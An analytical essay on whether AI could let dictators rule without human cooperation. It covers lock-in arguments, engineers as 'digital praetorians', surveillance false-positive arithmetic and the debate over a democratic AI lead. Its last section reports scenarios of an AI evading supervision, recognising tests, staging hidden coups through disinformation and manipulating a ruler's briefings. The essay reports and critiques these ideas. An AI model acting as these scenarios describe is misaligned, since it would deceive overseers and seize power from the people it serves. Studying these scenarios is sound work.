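Past dictatorships have ended or changed profoundly through revolt, reform, splits among the elite, defeat in war and the death of the ruler. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao Zedong died. If such endings were accidents, later rulers could learn to avoid them.

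*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could free rulers from needing people. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. One of its examples is the pharaoh Akhenaten, who stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten. He gave his buildings names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments were dismantled.

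Finnveden and colleagues report that Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Both could be right, because Sandberg's figure suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, while Caplan is concerned with regimes strong enough for the leader to die in office. AI could make succession matter less even if rulers still died, because a ruler could leave his instructions to systems that do not age and store copies in many places.

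Revolts and elite splits can bring down a ruler because he needs the people who turn against him. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime with unrivalled economic power could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber its human subjects, and could cheaply watch anyone who might threaten it. If the army were made up of AI systems that obeyed only the ruler, a general who defected could not take half of it with him.

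Defeat in war is harder to rule out. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid the problem by assuming an institution that already dominates the world or is backed by most of the world's powers. Davidson and colleagues accept that if plotters controlled only one state, other states could prevent lock-in, unless they had agreed by treaty not to interfere. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer societies were plainly richer and happier.

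This is why Caplan fears a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. In Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits that the figure involves guesswork.

AI might also block reform from above. If a successor wanted to follow Deng's example, the AI staff would still pursue the old ruler's aims. A living ruler could still change course, unless he had given up the power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues concede that hardly anyone may want to build an institution that its founders could not change.

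### Copies of one loyal model

Lock-in also requires AI whose aims stay the same. A regime with AGI could test a single model thoroughly and then staff every office with copies of it. The Stasi, by contrast, had to recruit and supervise each employee separately, and any of them could stop believing in the regime.

Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to keep the copies from drifting. Digital error correction can preserve their original instructions almost perfectly. The regime could often reset systems that do routine work to an already tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy that has had no experiences to change its aims, or ask many slightly different copies and follow the majority. It could also forbid its AI to think about questions that might lead to doubt.

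On this basis they argue that a dominant institution could feasibly last for millions of years, especially if it gave up growth and new technology, though they do not claim that this is likely. They are confident that AI could preserve instructions and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less sure that its AI would keep following the original aims. In 2022 they wrote that people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. Copying a model would also spread any flaw it had to every office that used it.

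### The premise that matters most

Most of this argument depends on machines being able to do the work of people who might refuse orders. AI with singular loyalty to a ruler gives him little if it can write memos but cannot disperse a crowd. Secret loyalties and exclusive access could still help him take power, but he would again need people to run the country afterwards.

How much work machines must take over depends on what the ruler wants. A few battalions of robots might be enough for a coup if human soldiers stayed out of it. Removing the checks on an elected leader would mostly require AI to do office work, the task closest to what present systems can do. Permanent rule without anyone's cooperation would take far more, because machines would also have to mine the metals, run the power stations and repair one another. If people still had to do any essential part of that work, they could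 refuse.

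## The view that rulers would stay dependent and be misled

Critics think rulers would still need people, at least to build and maintain the AI. They also think AI would give a ruler a less accurate picture of his country than he expects, because it would wrongly flag many people and learn from information that frightened citizens and officials had already distorted.

### The engineers who run the system

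Automation could replace many of the people a ruler depends on, but the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that it would make him more dependent on those who remain. An AI system needs a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain it, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected the Roman emperors and later auctioned the empire to the highest bidder.

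The engineers would have power even if they never openly disobeyed. They would decide which warnings to pass on, how to present them, and how suspicious a person has to look before the system reports that person. They could change a setting to take a plotter off the list of suspects or put a loyal minister on it.

In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky imagines a later ruler who gets such warnings through software. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay an alert by a few hours or make the cameras fail at the right moment. Their disloyalty might be harder to detect than it was in Leipzig, where commanders could count the militiamen who had stayed at home, because a late alert might look like a technical fault.

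In Egorov and Sonin's model, a weak dictator could choose a loyal but mediocre vizier. A ruler who depends on engineers faces the same problem but can't use that solution, because mediocre engineers may not be able to keep the system working.

Russia's treatment of its IT workers suggests that rulers know how hard these people are to replace. When specialists began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. That September, it also exempted tech workers from the mobilisation of reservists. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to hold on to all its engineers because it can't know in advance which few it will need. But Russia also needs IT workers to keep its banks and phone networks running. The policy shows that engineers are scarce, but it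 doesn't show that they have gained power over Putin, and the idea that engineers could keep a ruler from seeing what is happening is still hypothetical.

A ruler could also set two teams of engineers to watch each other, as rulers have long done with rival commanders. Each team would run its own system, and if only one team warned him about a plot, he would have a reason to question the other. This would take twice as many engineers, who are scarce, but it is possible with present technology.

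Davidson and colleagues describe a more radical possibility, in which loyal AI replaces the engineers too. This is not yet possible, because AI systems still need people to build and maintain them. Gunitsky expects them to keep needing people for the foreseeable future, although one prominent AI researcher told him that full autonomy was close.

If self-maintaining AI did come, somebody would first have to make it loyal to the ruler, who would be no better at judging that work. But he might have to trust them only once instead of every day. The argument about digital praetorians is therefore strong while people still maintain the system, but much weaker if the system can maintain itself.

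### Foreign suppliers

Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI and would have to rent it from abroad. Gunitsky extends the praetorian argument to these countries, whose rulers would depend on foreigners. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's largest AI project, a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A government in this position could lose the AI agents that do part of its work if the US government ordered it, much as foreign users temporarily lost Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026.

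Foreign guards can be safer for a ruler, though, because they have no family ties to rival factions. This is why Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard and why Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Renting AI from abroad might similarly make a palace coup less likely, while giving the supplier's government leverage over the ruler.

A regime can avoid being cut off by using an open model, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can withdraw a copy that already runs on the regime's own machines. This option exists today. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) notes that China's developers publish their models openly, while Russia's own models lag behind American and Chinese ones. But a regime that uses an open model again needs local engineers to run and adapt it, and would also have to trust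 that the developer had not hidden a loyalty in it.

### The calibration dilemma

Even a ruler with perfectly loyal engineers has to decide whom to suspect, a problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Software that predicts dissent in effect gives each person a score, and someone must choose the score at which the police investigate. A low threshold catches more opponents but also wrongly flags more people as threats, and they and their families may turn against the regime. A high threshold avoids most of these errors but misses more real opponents.

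The choice is especially hard because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a rate of one in ten thousand, which would mean 5,000 organisers in a country with 50 million adults. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 4,750 organisers but also flags 499,950 of the other 49,995,000 adults. The police receive 504,700 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an organiser.

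The table compares this detector with a more accurate one and with two ways of screening people twice. All the error rates are assumptions.

| Screening method | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, wrongly flags 1% | 4,750 | 499,950 | 0.9% |
| One detector, wrongly flags 0.01% | 4,750 | about 5,000 | 49% |
| Two 1% detectors with independent mistakes | about 4,510 | about 5,000 | 47% |
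| Two detectors, the second repeating half of the first's false positives | about 4,510 | about 250,000 | under 2% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of innocent people, the list would shrink to about 9,750 names, and almost half of them would be organisers. The regime would still have to choose between two kinds of error, but both could do it much less harm, and a brutal police force might be satisfied with a list that was right half the time.

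Even the first list is useful to the police, because it reduces the search from 50 million people to about half a million and misses only 250 organisers. If it took one officer a day to check each name, 2,000 officers would need about a year. A force as large relative to the population as the Stasi would have 330,000 employees and finish in less than two days.

Checking alerts takes much more work if the system rescans everyone daily and keeps flagging new people. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the alerts to pile up and human checking to cancel out the speed that made AI attractive. A regime could let the software act without checks, but then every false positive might lead to a wrongful punishment.

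Organisers would also try to hide from better detectors, and can do so by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or moving from public posts to private chats. A model trained on last year's protests may rely on habits that people have since dropped. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The regime would also struggle to measure its detector's accuracy, since it would need to know which organisers the detector had missed.

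### Screening people twice

A second detector seems like an easy solution. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the two together would flag about 5,000 innocent people instead of about 500,000, but would miss about 240 more organisers.

But two detectors that use the same phone records are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A delivery driver who visits dozens of addresses and messages strangers all day might look like an organiser to both. If the second detector repeated half of the first's false positives, about 250,000 innocent people would remain on the list.

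The second stage needs different evidence from the first if it is to make different mistakes. An informer in the suspect's circle or an officer who knows the neighbourhood could provide it, but AI was supposed to make such people unnecessary. Present systems can improve on a single scan, but a ruler who wants the full benefit of a second stage probably still needs people. A future AI agent might get independent evidence by befriending suspects online, if it could avoid discovery.

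Detection is also much more reliable when the police already have a list of suspects. If one in ten people on a watch list were organisers, the first detector would be correct about 91 percent of the time. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of people the state already suspects. Russia has used its face-recognition system Sfera to arrest people known from earlier protests before they could attend new ones (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). The dilemma is therefore a much better argument against predicting who will become an opponent than against hunting known opponents.

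### China's exit from zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's attempt to eliminate covid. The Health Code system gave people a colour, typically green, yellow or red, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. It coded some people red by mistake, and they were quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

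Officials could also abuse the codes. In Henan province in 2022, people rushed to withdraw their savings from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any forbidden words. Resistance to the lockdowns had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or put pressure on some protesters.

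Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of swing "threshold whiplash". A regime tightens control until the errors and grievances cause a backlash, then suddenly loosens control and tries to repair the damage.

The case is good evidence that a state with enormous surveillance powers can misjudge how much its people will put up with. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent, because the codes were designed to find infection, not opponents. Many people would have hated the lockdowns even if every code had been correct, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say that economic and administrative strain also played a part. In Henan, officials chose the targets on purpose, so the problem there was not a false positive. The Communist Party gave way on one policy, punished some protesters anyway and stayed in power, which suggests that a regime can survive whiplash.

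### When errors serve the ruler

A regime that rules by fear may not mind if its surveillance makes many mistakes. Foreign Affairs argued in 2020 that once citizens assume software is watching them, they change their behaviour without physical repression.

Global Voices describes how this can work in Russia. In June 2026 a court sentenced a 15-year-old to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. A pensioner identified from surveillance footage got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Both had written the words, so neither case was a false positive. But such punishments warn others that the state may identify them later, even if no officer is watching now.

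Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". In the panopticon, a prison imagined by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, one guard could watch any inmate at any time, so inmates would have to behave as if he were always watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that the bluff can produce far more obedience than a regime could enforce. But they think it is fragile, because fear can turn to anger when people see the system fail, as when women in Tehran defied the cameras that enforced the dress code.

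Present AI systems can frighten people into keeping quiet even when the systems are inaccurate. But people have a reason to keep quiet only if it makes them safer, and a detector that often flags loyal citizens weakens that reason. Someone also has to carry out the punishments, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

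A regime can reduce the backlash by concentrating its errors on a minority. In Xinjiang, where the state has applied AI-driven risk scores to the Uyghur population, a false positive can badly harm the person flagged but may lose the ruler very little support among the majority.

### Distorted information

Fear also makes it harder for a ruler to learn what people think, because frightened people feign loyalty and hide their grievances. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification". The more a regime frightens its people, the less it can tell from their obedience whether they support it.

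Farrell, Newman and Wallace made an earlier version of this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), writing that AI could undermine autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' own ideologies and fantasies. They were replying to the many people who expected China's huge supply of data to give it an advantage. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, for example, had called data the new oil and China the new OPEC. Farrell and colleagues thought autocracies were probably at least as prone to bias as democracies, and that autocratic leaders would find it harder to notice and correct.

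Officials also distort the information that reaches the leadership. Local officials have a reason to hide unrest if the leadership demands stability, and to exaggerate threats if it demands vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies selling surveillance software may overstate its reliability.

AI could make these distortions worse by learning from them. Suppose workers in one town complain online about unpaid wages and then block a road. The local party secretary, who fears for his promotion, records the blockade as a traffic accident. A model trained on his records learns that such complaints are harmless, so when workers in another town make the same complaints, it reports a low risk of unrest. The false record could also mislead a human analyst, but the ruler may trust a precise risk score more than an analyst's judgment because it looks like a measurement.

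A ruler can try to bypass his officials by having AI examine the raw data. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. This is good evidence that current software can find what officials want to hide. But local governments began rolling the system back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Future AI that replaced those officials would remove this obstacle.

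However, replacing officials would not make ordinary citizens more honest. People who know that the state reads their messages can hide their views there too. Payments and movements are harder to fake, but they reveal less about what people believe. To train or test AI that could identify silent opponents, as Amodei imagines, a regime would need reliable examples of people's real opinions, which are scarce when people are afraid to share them.

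A misled ruler may still last a long time. According to Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but nearly 25 years since then. This makes it hard to argue that digital tools have generally brought dictators down. It doesn't prove that the tools keep them in power, because many other things changed after 2000 and most of those years came before today's AI. Bad information could also make a secure ruler more dangerous to other countries, for instance if his systems led him to believe that he would easily win a war.

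Elected governments face many of the same problems. An agency that searched 50 million citizens for 5,000 terrorists with the same detector would get the same 504,700 names, and its officials could also manipulate their targets. But journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the mistakes, and voters can punish leaders for them. An elected leader who used AI to silence these critics would lose the people most likely to tell him when the AI was wrong.

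## The view that democracies should get ahead first, and its critics

Some writers think the danger depends heavily on which governments have the best AI, because courts, journalists and voters can catch an elected government's mistakes. They accept that future AI could free rulers from needing people, and conclude that democracies should build it first and stay ahead of autocracies, especially China. Critics reply that democracies already misuse AI, and that other countries see a lead meant for defence as hegemony.

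### Why supporters want a lead

Amodei argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped developing advanced AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a ban. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. His second-greatest worry is democracies with competitive AI.

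Amodei also thinks that countries need strong AI to defend themselves against strong AI. Drones can fight drones, and better software can stop hackers, but only if the defender's systems are about as good as the attacker's. A country that fell behind might never catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next. He therefore wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. A coalition with the strongest AI could defend its members and limit what autocracies do with their own AI.

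Supporters also have to explain why democracies can be trusted with such tools. They point to the laws that normally stop armies and spy agencies from acting against their own population, and to voters, who can remove the people in charge. China's people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI, and they have no say in what it does.

Buchanan and Collins (2026) make a similar case in *The Bitter Struggle*, a book due out in November. Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI under President Biden, and Tantum Collins is a former director for technology and national security. According to their publisher, they argue that the United States and its allies must not lose this contest, and that democracies are so far failing to use the AI they invent. But they think the deepest challenge is the conflicts that AI will cause within democracies, such as that between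 security and liberty.

### How large a lead, and how to keep it

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the most detailed version of the plan, proposing a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In May 2026 the company estimated that America led by "at least several months", but said such estimates are uncertain.

The plan depends mainly on chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by using smuggled chips and renting data centres abroad. They also use "distillation", which means training their own models on the answers of American ones, which they obtain through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the United States and its allies stopped these practices, the shortage of chips would hold China back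 much more.

Anthropic expects a lead of this size to deter aggression and make AI safer. In a close race, companies would release models sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

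These figures are a reason to prefer that American laboratories stay ahead, but they don't show that a bigger lead would make those laboratories more careful. American companies also race each other, and a lead over China doesn't slow that race. Amodei replies that a common legal framework could govern competition within democracies, but no such framework covers competition between democracies and China.

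Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused the company of exaggerating risks to win regulation that mainly hurts open models, a charge Amodei rejects, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

### The limits supporters set for democracies

Supporters also want limits on how elected governments use AI. Amodei compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

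Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate uses of AI. American law may not be enough to prevent the surveillance. The constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but he thinks it would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

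Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay, suggests more specific limits:

- A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, or the weapons' makers might train them to respond to lawful oversight.
- The law would ban the use of such weapons at home, including by the police.
- Agencies could no longer get round privacy law by buying personal data from companies and analysing it in bulk.
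- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's in that case.

Under the last proposal, businesses could use equally good AI to contest audits by the tax office imagined earlier, which audits every business that gives money to the opposition. But the proposal would not help people who do not know that the government is acting against them, such as those under secret surveillance.

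Buchanan also wants limits on the state. GZERO Media reports that, in his view, the United States must out-innovate China, use its AI for national security and keep the technology from concentrating too much power in companies or the state. The last two goals conflict, because using AI for national security means giving the executive powerful tools.

Suppliers face the same tension. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department and other security agencies extensively used models from his company, Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic and the department were in dispute over limits on that use. The Decoder notes that Anthropic also works with Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. That doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but in The Decoder's view his products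 could still help strengthen autocracy at home.

### Six systems in six countries

The critics' best evidence comes from systems that governments already use. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems and expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between kinds of regime.

They chose systems with credible evidence of AI that governments or others use for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They also wanted a range of political regimes and enough public information in English. Using sources such as technical audits, investigative reporting and procurement notices, they followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that enabled any of six practices:

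- *Coercive capacity* is the executive's hold over force, threats and harassment.
- *Accountability erosion* is the removal or weakening of oversight.
- *Symbolic safeguards* are checks that exist but that nobody properly enforces.
- *Information control* is the monopolising or manipulation of information, including through invasive surveillance.
- *Anticipatory repression* is coercion or intimidation before people have acted.
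- *Boundary control* is the use of categories that exclude some groups, especially minorities, from political life and basic rights.

| System | Country | Use | Practices with enabling features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading number plates | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
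| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Boundary control |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying militants in Gaza | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing Xinjiang | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
| Sfera | Russia | Face recognition in the Moscow metro | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

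The features did not clearly follow regime type. Lavender, from Israel, which the study classes as an electoral democracy, enables as many of the practices as either autocratic system. The Israeli military says analysts check whether each target meets the criteria of international law. But according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

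In the United States, police officers who search Flock Safety's data must record their reason, but many write something so vague that an audit reveals little. The company's network reaches more than 6,000 cities. Its customers, who include businesses, residents' associations and private citizens, own the data their cameras collect. Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmentation can help a system escape oversight, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. The fragmentation also allows federal agents to get data through informal arrangements that sidestep state laws.

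Regime type made some difference. Bernard notes that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. An American police officer who writes a vague reason for a search is evading a rule, whereas Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security services.

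The study also records which features a system has but does not measure how much harm they do. It counts both SlimmeCheck and the Xinjiang platform as examples of boundary control. SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch nationality, and Amsterdam shut it down after audits found bias. The Xinjiang platform is linked to cameras that try to recognise Uyghurs, and it selects people for detention and re-education camps. Lavender is a wartime system aimed at people who cannot vote in Israeli elections, so it provides little evidence about how well a democracy's checks protect its own citizens.

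The study by Sania and colleagues is good evidence that being a democracy doesn't by itself keep a government from building and buying AI with dangerous features. But it can't show whether democratic checks usually fail, because they left the features that might restrain such systems for later research.

### How the lead looks from outside

Critics also object to how a lead would affect other countries. In Anthropic's preferred future, American AI is the "backbone of the global economy", and Chinese AI companies can compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. Washington also has much more leverage over Beijing in that future, on trade as well as AI.

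*Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a blunter passage from an earlier essay by Amodei. It describes a coalition that would use AI for "robust military superiority (the stick)", share the benefits of AI (the carrot) with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy, and isolate its worst adversaries. If the coalition's lead were large enough to be decisive, this would amount to hegemony.

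China's government set out its objection in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It claims that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI, and using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

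Amodei's coalition would do most of this deliberately. Its members would deny adversaries advanced chips, and he wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That is close to the third aim on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, taking down other governments, though the targets would be dictatorships.

The Chinese position is self-serving too. An equal right to AI, combined with a ban on interference, would protect a government that used AI against its own citizens. Anthropic also accuses the Communist Party of using AI to hack governments and companies across the world, which would be hard to reconcile with respect for other countries' sovereignty. But the objection may still help to predict what China will do, because leaders who believe that the United States wants a permanent advantage have a reason to build faster and to distrust offers of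 cooperation on safety.

Supporters answer that the coalition would be open to everyone. In Amodei's version, members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Communist Party could join only by giving up methods it may think it needs to stay in power.

### Whether safeguards can keep up

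Supporters think democracies can build safeguards while they build their lead. Amodei would require governments to accept limits on how they use AI at home before they could join the coalition. A government that feels secure may also be more willing to restrain its own agencies.

Critics expect urgency to weaken the safeguards instead. The six systems provide some support for this view. Sania and colleagues found that security crises helped prompt three of the six, in the United States, Israel and China. Britain has expanded its use of facial recognition vans even though it regulates the technology only through a patchwork of recommendations.

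American policy shows a similar imbalance. Three administrations in a row have restricted China's access to advanced chips, while the rule against buying citizens' data in bulk is still a proposal. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to his "country of geniuses". If he is right, governments will have powerful AI well before the law limits how they use it.

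Part of the case for a lead is that governments hesitate to regulate when they fear falling behind. If so, this also counts against the case, because they will hesitate until they feel safely ahead. Anthropic describes the competition as ongoing, with no finish line, so an executive could always argue that the lead was still too small to risk new restrictions.

### What each side would have to show

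Supporters need evidence that democratic checks hold when a leader gains tools he wants to keep. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are confirmed to have dismantled, and it was an easy case because it belonged to a city and officials had data showing that it performed worse than the existing system. A harder test would be a national surveillance system that worked well and the government considered vital in a crisis. For the checks to hold, a court or parliament would have to find out about the system and order the government to stop using it, and the government would have to obey.

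Supporters would also have to show that a lead would help people living under autocracies. The Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced cameras, but according to Sania and colleagues it uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. A Chinese government that was two years behind in 2028 would still have much better AI than it needed to apply such rules. A lead might protect Taiwan or an American power station without making anyone in Xinjiang safer.

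Critics would have to show not just that democracies commit abuses, but that those abuses last about as long and go unpunished about as often as in autocracies, or that stronger executives at home are a bigger danger than an autocracy with the best AI. They would also need another way to keep China from taking the lead if democracies slowed down, such as an agreement that each side could verify.

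Researchers could test part of this by following similar tools in several democracies and autocracies for years, recording who discovered each abuse and whether anyone stopped it. But the results would come from systems that still need people to act on what they find. If an elected president had automated police who obeyed only him, a court could rule against him but have nobody to enforce the ruling.

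## The view that no government could keep such AI under control

Some writers argue that AI strong enough to give a government hegemony would also be strong enough to escape its control, so the state that built it would become its victim. An elected president, for example, could use automated police to defy the courts only if the police obeyed him, and these writers doubt that any ruler could count on that. If they are right, it matters much less whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds such AI first.

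### Why a more capable system might be harder to control

Pistono and Yampolskiy give several reasons for this view, though they wrote mostly about people who build harmful AI on purpose. The main one comes from Yampolskiy's earlier proposal to treat AGI research as unethical. A true AGI could solve any kind of problem and improve itself, so it might outcompete people in every field. A government can usually control its staff because it has more information, lawyers and soldiers than any of them. It would lose much of that advantage over a system that was better than people at intelligence work, law and war.

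Supervision might fail too. In one scenario, the AI predicts which behaviour would attract attention and avoids it. It runs what looks like a normal company, and the human employees don't know who is in charge. Supervisors also have to decide in advance what to forbid, but a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could invent dangers that nobody had predicted.

Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that greater intelligence would not make the AI loyal either. They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence can have any goals.

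Rulers have long employed people more able than themselves, and Egorov and Sonin's clever vizier was also dangerous. But a ruler could frighten a vizier, whereas fear and punishment do not work on bots, according to SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a guide to the 2024 book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A ruler can, however, test and reset an AI, which no emperor could do with a vizier. Testing becomes much less useful if the AI can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

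These reasons suggest that control could fail, but they don't prove that it must. Pistono and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about this, because they also describe superintelligent AI obeying governments and dictators, which assumes that somebody controls it. They also suggest that safety researchers might repair a malevolent system.

### Coups staged by the AI

In their 2016 paper, Pistono and Yampolskiy write that an AI could easily stage coups as people have, by spreading false information and arranging assassinations. With access to the world's communications, it could stage several coups at once and simulate the consequences of each. It could also incite governments and populations against one another.

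The AI would stay hidden throughout. Governments would believe they were fighting terrorists or foreign enemies, and their attacks on each other would leave them too weak to resist. Pistono and Yampolskiy think open military action is very unlikely unless everything else fails, because it would give people time to organise a defence.

In this scenario, a state's own tools of control help the AI. It reads emails, messages and phone calls to plan its next move, and it gets into systems that agencies such as the NSA have deliberately weakened for spying. It could also take over an existing surveillance state instead of building one. Pistono and Yampolskiy add that the more power a few people hold, the easier it is for an AI to seize control. A government that had used AI to eliminate every rival centre of power would therefore have already removed many of the obstacles to an AI takeover.

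The passage is speculation, and it makes coups sound easier than they are. Pistono and Yampolskiy don't explain how a hidden AI would occupy the key buildings or stop the rest of the army from intervening. Global chaos could also damage the power stations and chip factories that the AI needed. The point about concentrated power is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the AI's ability to plan dozens of coups.

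### Whether dictators are easier to capture

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI could gain control of a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". Harari notes that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them risked being overthrown or turned into puppets by their subordinates. An AI with enough power could pose the same threat to a dictator.

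An AI could take power without using force. Suppose it prepares a ruler's daily briefing and decides which reports he sees. It could make officials who question its work look disloyal, and he might then dismiss the people best able to show him its mistakes. Harari thinks this kind of takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and that all it still requires is for leaders to trust the algorithm enough.

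But a paranoid ruler may be slow to trust an AI. He could limit what it controls or compare its advice with a rival system's. Harari's argument applies most strongly to a ruler who has already replaced most of his advisers with AI, because he has few other ways to find out that it is misleading him.

The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, disagrees with Harari about democracies. He considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democratic ones, because both are building AI into their basic functions. In his view, AI is changing all states in ways that put it beyond political and legal control, so worrying that it will fall into the wrong hands misses the point. He notes that in 2021 Palantir's chief technology officer said the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system".

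Veitch argues that the law can't deal with autonomous AI because an AI is not a legal person and the threat of punishment doesn't affect it. But a court can still punish the company that runs an AI or order it to turn off the computers. This would be harder with systems that run on decentralised networks and control their own money and computing power, which Veitch also discusses, but no such system governs a country.

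Harari and Veitch may both be partly right. Separate institutions make it harder to capture a state by manipulating one person, as Harari argues. But they offer less protection if the president's office, the courts and the newspapers all rely on the same AI model, because a single fault could mislead them all.

### The attack on Hugging Face

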